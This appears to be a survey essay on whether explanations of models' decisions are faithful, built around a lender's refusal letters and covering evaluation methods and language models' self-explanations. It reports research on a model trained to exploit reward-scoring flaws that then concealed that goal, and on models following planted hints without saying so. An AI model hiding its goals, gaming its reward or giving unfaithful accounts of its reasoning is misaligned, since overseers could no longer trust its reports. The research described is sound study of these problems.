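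A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. "The model collects wood when it is running low" may be true without determining whether the next move is left or up, so a prediction based on it can fail. A false claim can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. The score also depends on who makes the predictions. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX dropped to 0.28, though it still came first.

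FAX may also get easier tests than its rivals, because the evaluator derives them from each explanation. If a FAX explanation reports what happened when the iron was removed, the evaluator can test the same change and repeat the reported result as its prediction. Kim and colleagues gave such copied tests less weight in a separate experiment with tabular data, but not in the game. They acknowledge that difficulty may vary and suggest adding a fixed set of test situations. They also didn't compare FAX with a language model that could run the target model equally often without testing particular claims. It is therefore unclear how much of FAX's large improvement comes from testing claims and how much from seeing more of the model's behaviour.

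### Right answers from familiar data

The separate experiment used three well-known datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending. The evaluator had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the target model's estimate, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, although it had no way to examine the target model. FAX scored 0.70 with its tests and 0.71 without them.

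Such a language model can do well because it has general knowledge of the subject. Any sensible credit model scores applicants lower for late payments, so an explanation that includes this rule will correctly predict the decisions of most credit models. The explanation describes what usually determines creditworthiness, and the target model happens to fit that pattern.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset (blood glucose, loan amount and number of prior crimes) and retrained the target models. The unaided language model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX's score barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the fall came from the reoffending data. The unaided model's score rose on the diabetes data, so general knowledge can still produce a good score without the main feature.

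In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in tests where one language model predicts another model's answers. They chose examples so that the target model was right on half of them, which meant a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Some predictors scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanations or examples of the target's answers, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed little. For a classifier that identified dentists, physicians and surgeons from their biographies, one explanation listed "teeth" as a sign of a dentist, while another listed only "professor" as a sign against one. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either explanation.

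Replacing the labels with names like "Class 1" was meant to force the predictors to use the explanations. But it created another shortcut, because an explanation could score well by revealing which label was which. The highest-scoring explanations in this test named the class without describing how the model chose it.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target model's errors, since knowing the right answer doesn't help predictors anticipate them. Another safeguard is to subtract the score that predictors reach without the explanation, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does.

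### Rebuilding the formula from the text

When the target model is a short formula, a program can check the whole explanation at once. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, did this for symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. One language model describes the formula in words. A second one, which sees only the description, writes down the formula it implies, and a program compares the two on 200 inputs:

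δ = max |g(x) − f(x)|

Here f is the original formula, g is the rebuilt one, and δ is the largest difference between their outputs. The description passes if δ is at most 2% of the outcome's standard deviation in the data.

Suppose a lender's formula adds 0.054 to the risk for each late payment, and the letter says "about five percentage points each". For someone with ten late payments, the formula rebuilt from the letter is off by 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the limit is 0.004, so the letter fails because of this rounding.

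The first description gives only the overall trend. If it fails the test, the language model writes a more detailed one, up to a full account of every term. In 250 runs on five datasets, 84% eventually passed, and 57% did so at one of the two simplest levels. Success ranged from 62% to 100% between datasets, and the 100% was for a formula that just multiplied two variables.

A description can pass even when the formula fits the data poorly, as it should, because the test checks whether the description is faithful to the formula. On one dataset, the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation, yet 90% of the runs passed.

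If the second language model's first formula was wrong, though, it was given the size of the error and another try. Most of the successful runs passed on the first try, but a pass on the second doesn't prove that the description alone was enough, because the model also had the error to work from.

The test also rewards completeness that few readers want. A letter that gives the two main reasons for a refusal but leaves out a minor one would fail, while a formula spelled out in words would pass. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test whether people understood the descriptions. Their formulas also had at most 17 elements, so the method is of little use for a credit model made of hundreds of decision trees.

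Rebuilding is a weaker check on descriptions of a language model's internal state. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation (the numbers inside a model at one point in its processing) in English, and another rebuilds the activation from that text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared descriptions by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the real one. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A false detail in a paragraph may hardly change the rebuilt activation, whereas a wrong sign in a short formula usually changes its output noticeably. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a successful rebuild shows only that the text contains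 enough information to recreate the activation.

### Reasons that overlap

Editing the input works for far more models than rebuilding a formula does, but it can mislead when features act together. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or late payments, and an applicant has both. If FAX clears her late payments, she is still refused, so the claim that they counted against her looks false. Raising her income instead gives the same result. FAX could then drop both claims, although either problem alone was enough for a refusal.

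Changing both features at once would reveal the mistake. FAX allows this but doesn't require it. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to try. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a similar case in text classification, where an utterance keeps its label whichever single word is removed.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, offers a way to interpret an edit that changes nothing. His method compares a feature's effect on this person with its effect on other people, and also measures what the person's remaining features do without it. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income, half have late payments, and the two are unrelated. The table shows changes in the probability of refusal for three lenders:

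| Lender's rule and applicant | Her low income, given the rest of her file | A low income, given a random file | The rest of her file, with a random income | Oh's label for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses for either problem; she has both | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Redundant |
| Refuses only for both; she has no late payments | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Gated (switched off) |
| Ignores income; she has both problems | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | Inactive |

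An ordinary edit gives only the first column of numbers, which is always zero. In tests on trained models, Oh's method correctly identified 74% of redundant features and 76% of gated ones. The two could never be distinguished by standard interaction scores alone.

The sentence "We refused you because of your late payments" is ambiguous. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that such a reason can mean that the decision depended on the late payments or that they were enough to produce it. Suppose the applicant also has a second problem. If the lender refuses anyone with either problem, the late payments were enough, but the decision did not depend on them. If the lender refuses only people with both, the decision depended on the late payments, but they were not enough. Tests that remove the stated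 reason and tests that keep only the stated reason can therefore give different results about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which test to use.

US lenders must send applicants a notice after refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons it gives by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be changed, much as SHAP does. Suppose one lender refuses anyone with either low income or late payments, while another refuses only people with both. For an applicant with both problems, and a reference profile with neither, this method splits the refusal equally between the two factors at each lender. Both lenders would send her the same letter, although she has to fix both problems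 at the first and only one at the second. The notice is supposed to help people improve their applications, but the official interpretation of the notice rules doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against them.

### Applicants who could not exist

Changing only one feature can produce an impossible person. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A credit model will still return a number for a 22-year-old who has spent thirty years at one address, but nothing in its training data supports that number. Kim and colleagues say a test with an impossible input should count as inconclusive, but this works only if someone notices the input is impossible.

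A dishonest lender could exploit this with a model that discriminates against real people but behaves differently on artificial inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) discusses such models, whose discrimination doesn't show up in the explanations. FAX's editing tool would correctly report what such a model did with an edited application, but an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion about real applicants.

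Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that uses only real cases. It finds people who resemble the applicant on the features listed as important in the explanation, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about her. It detected this kind of manipulation every time. However, a feature can predict a decision without influencing it. For example, renting can predict a decision based on income if most renters have low incomes. Editing the input could separate renting from income, but only by creating applicants unlike most in the lender's records.

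### The route inside the model

Even a complete record of a model's outputs would not establish how the model computed them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks that return the same outputs for the same inputs at a fixed delay. One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a one-way chain. Tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

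Training can produce such differences without anyone planning them. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All of them reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer varied in size. It had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

Examining a model's internals doesn't always identify a single route to its output either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many different circuits that reproduced a small network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. He et al. confirmed 220 of 223 claims about the internals of language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. But their typical claim is that some group of at most two or three components is enough for a task, which can be true of more than one group.

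The refused applicant may not need to know how the model reached its decision, because if two credit models give the same result for every possible application, the same advice will help her with either. An engineer who wants to change the model does need to know. In Kim's 2018 mortgage example, the bank's fake applications revealed the effect of an African American name but not the link through postcodes. The bank would have to find that link before it could remove it.

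## Why a model's account of its own decision can be wrong

Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a language model that reads each application, decides and writes the reason itself. The reason it gives a refused applicant may be incomplete, because language models often leave out what influenced their decisions. Psychologists reported much the same about people in the 1970s. The model's explanation may still seem better than a narrator's, because people usually assume that whoever made a decision knows the reasons for it.

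### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. It produces both the decision "refused" and the explanation "Your income was too low" this way. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that the explanation is the output of another run of the model. Nothing in the process makes the model look up how it reached the decision. Asking for the decision and the reason in one prompt doesn't change that, although it may change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself affects how often it is right.

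A model learns what a reason looks like from text that people wrote. Lenders commonly cite low income and late payments, so a model explaining a refused loan will probably cite them too, whatever led to the refusal. Developers then train the model on human conversations to make its answers helpful. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) observed in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that models trained this way often add explanations to their answers. People who rate answers can tell whether a reason is clear and sensible, but they can't see whether it is the real one. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an applicant who says she thinks her income was the problem is more likely to be told that it was.

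Training can even teach a model to conceal its reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Claude that had deliberately been given the goal of exploiting supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The training also penalised it for mentioning the flaws, and afterwards it concealed its goal when people asked about it. Yet an internal feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) representing the flaws was active in all 100 conversations the researchers checked.

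### Missing causes and idle reasoning

An explanation can leave out something that led the model to its answer. Even when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer may not have depended on that reasoning at all.

Suppose the model writes that the repayments would take up 45% of the applicant's income, that this is too much, and that it therefore refuses the loan. If changing the 45% to 15% in the text would lead it to approve, the decision depended on the written reasoning. But the model may have applied such a strict limit only because of the applicant's name, which the reasoning never mentions. Now suppose the model refuses at once and then writes, "Your income was too low." That sentence came too late to influence the decision, but it is still accurate if a higher income would have led to approval.

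Lindsey and colleagues could sometimes see inside the model whether written reasoning did any work. They built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features and traced which ones influenced which. Then they suppressed some of those features in the real model to check that its output changed as the tracing predicted. They compared three calculations:

- To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the tracing showed that it really did so.
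- To find the cosine of 23,423, which is too hard for it, the model claimed to use a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing showed no sign of any calculation.
- In another problem it had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, as if it had calculated it.

When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer in the last problem, the model's written reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion never changed the result. It would be hard to tell from the text alone which calculation the model had really done.

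The method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does. It could have missed a calculation in the calculator case. The team also had a good idea of what it would find in these examples, but an auditor of loan decisions would not have that advantage.

### Prompts with a planted influence

Researchers can also detect a missing cause without examining the model's internals, by adding a known influence to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained worked examples whose correct answer was always (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. These influences pulled the models towards wrong answers, lowering their accuracy by up to 36 percentage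 points.

The explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer. In one example, a model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Without the planted pattern, the model explained that such shots are part of football. With the pattern, it called the sentence implausible and said the phrase probably belonged to another sport.

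These models wrote only short reasoning. Later "reasoning models" were trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which might have made their written reasoning more complete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

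A hint test works only if the model follows hints, because an explanation need not mention a hint that the model ignored. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that weaknesses like following hints disappear as models improve. Good results on these tests could therefore mean that a model explains itself more faithfully or just that it is harder to mislead.

### Biases that nobody planted

An applicant for a loan is unlikely to slip the answer into her application, so the more worrying influences are those that occur in ordinary documents. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for them automatically in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided on job interviews, loans and university places. For the loans, the search worked like this:

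1. A language model reads 30 applications and lists features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that brings the feature out and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. A program compares how many decisions flipped in each direction. If the difference is too large for chance, the feature affects the decisions.
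5. Another language model checks the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. The feature counts as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of them.

In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debts relative to his income as an insurmountable problem when it refused, but found that his creditworthiness outweighed them when it approved. The model didn't give religion as a reason in either explanation.

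Across 2,500 applications, this model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions. These are all the unmentioned biases in the loan task:

| Feature | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Difference in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Command of English | Proficient speakers | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
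| Tone | Formal writers | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Race or ethnicity | Minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | Minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

The effects are small, and most applicants would get the same decision either way. But an applicant rejected because of her informal tone would receive a letter about her finances and would not learn that rewriting her application might have changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. They warn that the edited versions may differ in more than the intended feature.

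The 12.4% also needs careful interpretation, because some of the flipped decisions may be due to chance. The published size and significance of the religion effect imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, and where that caused the flip, its reasoning correctly left religion out. The evidence that religion mattered is the surplus of about 90 flips in favour of the minority religion. The model's reasoning cited religion in only about 43 of the 350 cases. Even if all 43 were among those 90, it left religion out of about half the decisions that religion changed.

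A model can mention a feature without reporting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often noted a feature and called it irrelevant. The check counts this as a mention, so a model that called religion irrelevant but was still influenced by it would not appear in the table.

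Training a model to reason at length didn't solve the problem. In the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without that training, although the biases were different.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found little sign that models hide embarrassing reasons when they predict people's incomes. Explanations were about 40% more likely to be highly misleading when the person's education changed between the two cases being compared, but a change of sex, race or age made no difference. Models may instead have trouble describing how they weigh the features that matter most to a task.

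### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation can also be wrong when the model has no reason to hide anything. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Tracing showed two calculations running side by side inside the model as it added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same features appeared when the text included the model's later explanation, so the follow-up question hadn't changed the method.

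The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the tracing showed no carrying and no sum of 3, 5 and 1. Claude is not the only model that adds differently from the way schools teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them by manipulating the spiral.

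Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which describe carrying the 1. It learned to add separately, as training reinforced whatever internal calculation gave the right answer, so its explanation need not match its calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that human texts contain no hints about how to do sums "in its head", so the model had to develop its own strategy.

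Claude's explanation is good for someone who only wants to check the sum, because carrying the 1 does show that 95 is correct. A loan decision has no right answer that a reader could check this way. If the model learned its own way of weighing applications from past decisions, and learned how to explain refusals from lenders' letters, its refusal letter might describe how lenders usually decide rather than how the model decided.

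### Whether a model can know what it did

Sarkar concludes that models cannot explain themselves. He argues that a real explanation of an output would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced it, and that a model without access to this information can't write one. He calls the texts such a model writes instead "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. His example is two New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

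Herrewijnen and colleagues accept a weaker version of the argument, that genuine introspection is unlikely. This version seems right, because a language model has components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible last words such as "rabbit" before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, and these features shaped the line. Some information about an earlier calculation could reach a later explanation in the same way. The addition case shows only that the model doesn't necessarily use that information.

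Claude also has an internal signal about what information it has. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This lets Claude answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but decline one about an unknown Michael Batkin. The signal sometimes responds to a familiar name even when the model has no other information about it, and the model then makes up an answer.

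A model may not need access to its internals to explain its decision correctly. Sarkar counts SHAP as a properly grounded explanation, but the version of SHAP that works with any model doesn't examine the model's internal activity. Its scores are grounded because it runs the model many times on different inputs. "Your late payments counted against you" is also a claim about what the model would have decided on a different application. A model could get that right without observing its own workings if it could predict its decision on that other application.

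*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. In a typical question, the model gets the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and has to give the second letter of the word it would write next, without writing the word first. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

The researchers trained one model on examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on unfamiliar tasks. If the examples contained all the relevant information, the two should do about equally well. If the first model did better, that would suggest it has information about itself that the second lacks.

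| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" will sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. It then predicted its new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time, while its predictions matched its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time. Memory of the earlier examples does not easily explain this. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out what it would write and reading off the second letter.

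These results contradict the claim that a model has no information about itself, but they don't show that it knows its reasons, because predicting "u" only requires knowing what the model would write. The ability appeared only after special training, and models without that training did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even the trained models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because a model can't simulate a whole review in one step. The same limit may apply to a loan decision with written reasoning, which is also a long output.

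The last row of the table matters most for explanations because it covers the kind of influence that models left out in the hint experiments. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint would sway Llama. The evidence on ordinary decisions is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did.

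*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence (2026)* rejects the demand for access. It argues that someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants a justification rather than a record of internal activity, and that people can't supply such a record either. That is a fair reply to Sarkar's standard, but a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision also needs to know which facts about her made a difference, and a model can justify a refusal well without identifying those facts correctly.

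### What people do when asked why

The claim that people can be wrong about why they made a decision goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually all denied it.

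A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier closely resembles the hint tests. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some people had first seen a different hint that Maier knew to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

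Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, using theories they share with others in their culture. They tested this with the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor. Different readers saw different facts about her, such as that she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their ratings.

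For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file did just as well, at 0.98, because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Binder and colleagues later gave language models essentially the same test.

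The studies don't show that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

Language models resemble people most in where their explanations come from. People draw on shared theories of what causes what, and models learned to explain from texts full of those theories. Both should therefore explain a decision correctly when the real cause is obvious, such as a very low income, and incorrectly when it is something nobody would think of as a reason, such as the order of the options or the tone of a letter.

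But people also know private facts about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson mention past experiences, current sensations and plans. Knowing these can make a person's account better than an outsider's, even if the person can't observe the mental process. A loan officer may remember that a similar borrower once defaulted. A language model that decides from the application alone has no such memories to report, although its training may have given it tendencies that nobody can infer from the application.

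A model's explanation can also be checked more directly than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people, because nobody can make the same decision again with no memory of the first time. A lender can give a language model the same application thousands of times with one line changed, and compare its decisions with the reasons it wrote.

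## Measuring whether self-explanations are faithful

Changing an application and running the model again shows what affects its decisions, but researchers still have to score the explanation against the result. This is hard because the explanation is free text, which can mention a fact without giving it as a reason, or give a reason in words that appear nowhere in the application. Most tests therefore check something simpler, such as whether the explanation mentions a particular word or whether someone who has read it can predict the model's next decision.

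### Adding a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested small language models they had trained to answer questions and explain the answers. In one task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither" and gave the explanation that not all men are tall.

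The researchers then changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit," and the model switched its answer to "contradiction". The new answer makes sense because the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation failed the test because it left out "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

To find such words, the researchers trained a second network to suggest insertions and tried four suggestions at each of four places in a text. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Depending on the model and the dataset, they found a failing insertion for 31% to 59% of the texts. Trying more words would have produced more failures, so these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. An added word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model weigh another part of the text differently. Atanasova and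 colleagues assumed this is rare but did not check.

They also tested explanations by turning them into new questions. One model's explanation was, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when the researchers asked the model whether "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking", it answered yes. On a common-sense dataset, 23% to 40% of explanations led to a different answer when the researchers fed them back in this way.

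### Mentioning only what mattered

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can pass the insertion test by copying its whole input into every explanation. A refusal letter that repeats the entire application includes the real reason, but the applicant can't tell which part of her application counted against her. The paper argues that an informative explanation must mention influential words more often than words that made no difference.

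Suppose a researcher adds 100 different words to loan applications, one at a time, and records whether each word changes the decision and whether the letter mentions it:

| | Letter mentions the word | Letter leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changed the decision | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Word made no difference | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The original insertion test uses only the first row, and the letters score 15 out of 30, or 50%. The correlation between influence and mention uses all four counts:

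φ = (15 × 60 − 15 × 10) / √(30 × 70 × 25 × 75) = 750 / 1,984 ≈ 0.38

A φ of 1 would mean that the letters mention exactly the words that changed the decision, and a φ of 0 would mean that whether a letter mentions a word is unrelated to whether that word changed the decision. Siegel, Heess and colleagues named this measure the phi-correlational counterfactual test (phi-CCT) in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025).

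If the letters mentioned every word, the first row would be 30 and 0 and the second 70 and 0. The top of the fraction would be 30 × 0 − 0 × 70 = 0. The bottom would also be 0, so φ is strictly undefined, but researchers count it as zero. Mentioning a random half of the words gives 15 × 35 − 15 × 35, which is also 0. These two strategies would have scored 100% and 50% on the original test.

Siegel and colleagues proved in general that if what a model mentions in its explanations is statistically unrelated to what influences its decisions, it can still get a perfect score on the original test, but its expected phi-CCT is no higher than 0. This makes phi-CCT safer than the original test as a training reward, which is how Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use it in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

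The 2024 version of the measure also measured how much the answer shifted. The original test counts a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues added up the changes in probability across all possible answers and halved the sum. In one text, inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a shift of 0.7, and the model explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, so phi-CCT doesn't use them, but it still accounts for 92% of the variation in the 2024 measure.

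The correlation can rank explanations in the opposite order from the original test. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, left out 24% of the influential words when it explained its answers to common-sense questions and 29% when it explained its judgments of sentence pairs, so the common-sense explanations scored better on the original test. But their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The common-sense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most words whether or not those words influenced the answer.

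### When influential words are rare

Phi-CCT also depends on how many of the added words are influential. In the invented table, the letters mention half of the influential words and one in seven of the others. For one dataset and one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, only 1.4% of the added words changed the answer. If the letters mentioned words at the same rates but only 1.4% of words were influential, φ would fall from 0.38 to 0.12. Most of the words they mentioned would then be irrelevant, because so few words would be influential. In such conditions the measure favours short explanations.

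To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measured the area under the outer edge of the points. With only one length, the area is:

(1 + 0.50 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.68

This score, called F-AUROC, stays at 0.68 however rare the influential words are, and uninformative explanations get 0.5.

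In a test of 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models within each family explained themselves more faithfully by these measures. However, the questions were about common sense, and a model that answers such questions correctly usually has a reason that also sounds good. The result may not hold when a model's actual reason would sound bad.

Insertion tests are also hard to interpret when the added word would be a strange reason to give for any answer. In one text, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the model has to decide whether the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle this, and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% probability to the answer that he is outdoors, and its explanation was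 that he is sweeping the ground.

That explanation fails the test, and rightly, because the man was sweeping the ground in both versions. But it is unclear what the model should have written. "He is outdoors because the building is greyish" would pass, although the word "greyish" may only have disturbed the calculation in a way unrelated to buildings. The test works better with words that are relevant to the question. Cheah and colleagues give the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding that Jordan did so "secretly" could change the model's answer about the motive from being helpful to taking credit, and any good explanation would then mention the secrecy.

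A program that searches for the added word also can't detect whether the explanation uses it sensibly. A letter that listed the influential words in no order and with no argument would get a perfect score.

### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other. Agreement between a model's answers and its explanations shows self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Separate parts of the model might produce the answers and the explanations, so the explanations could agree with the answers without describing how the model reached them.

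They make the same objection to tests of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one test, researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, and see whether the final answer changes. If the model still answers 6, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. But a model that can solve the problem without written reasoning may have ignored the mistake, so the test can't distinguish a model that disregards its reasoning from one that checks it against the question.

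Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked self-explanations using two other faithfulness measures. The two rankings differed so much that the choice of measure affected which explanations counted as the most faithful. A model's score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on another.

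Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, looks more closely at how the model uses its input. It uses SHAP to score how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much each contributed to the explanation. An explanation does better when the two sets of scores are more similar. If the late payments contributed heavily to a refusal but hardly at all to the letter, the letter would score poorly.

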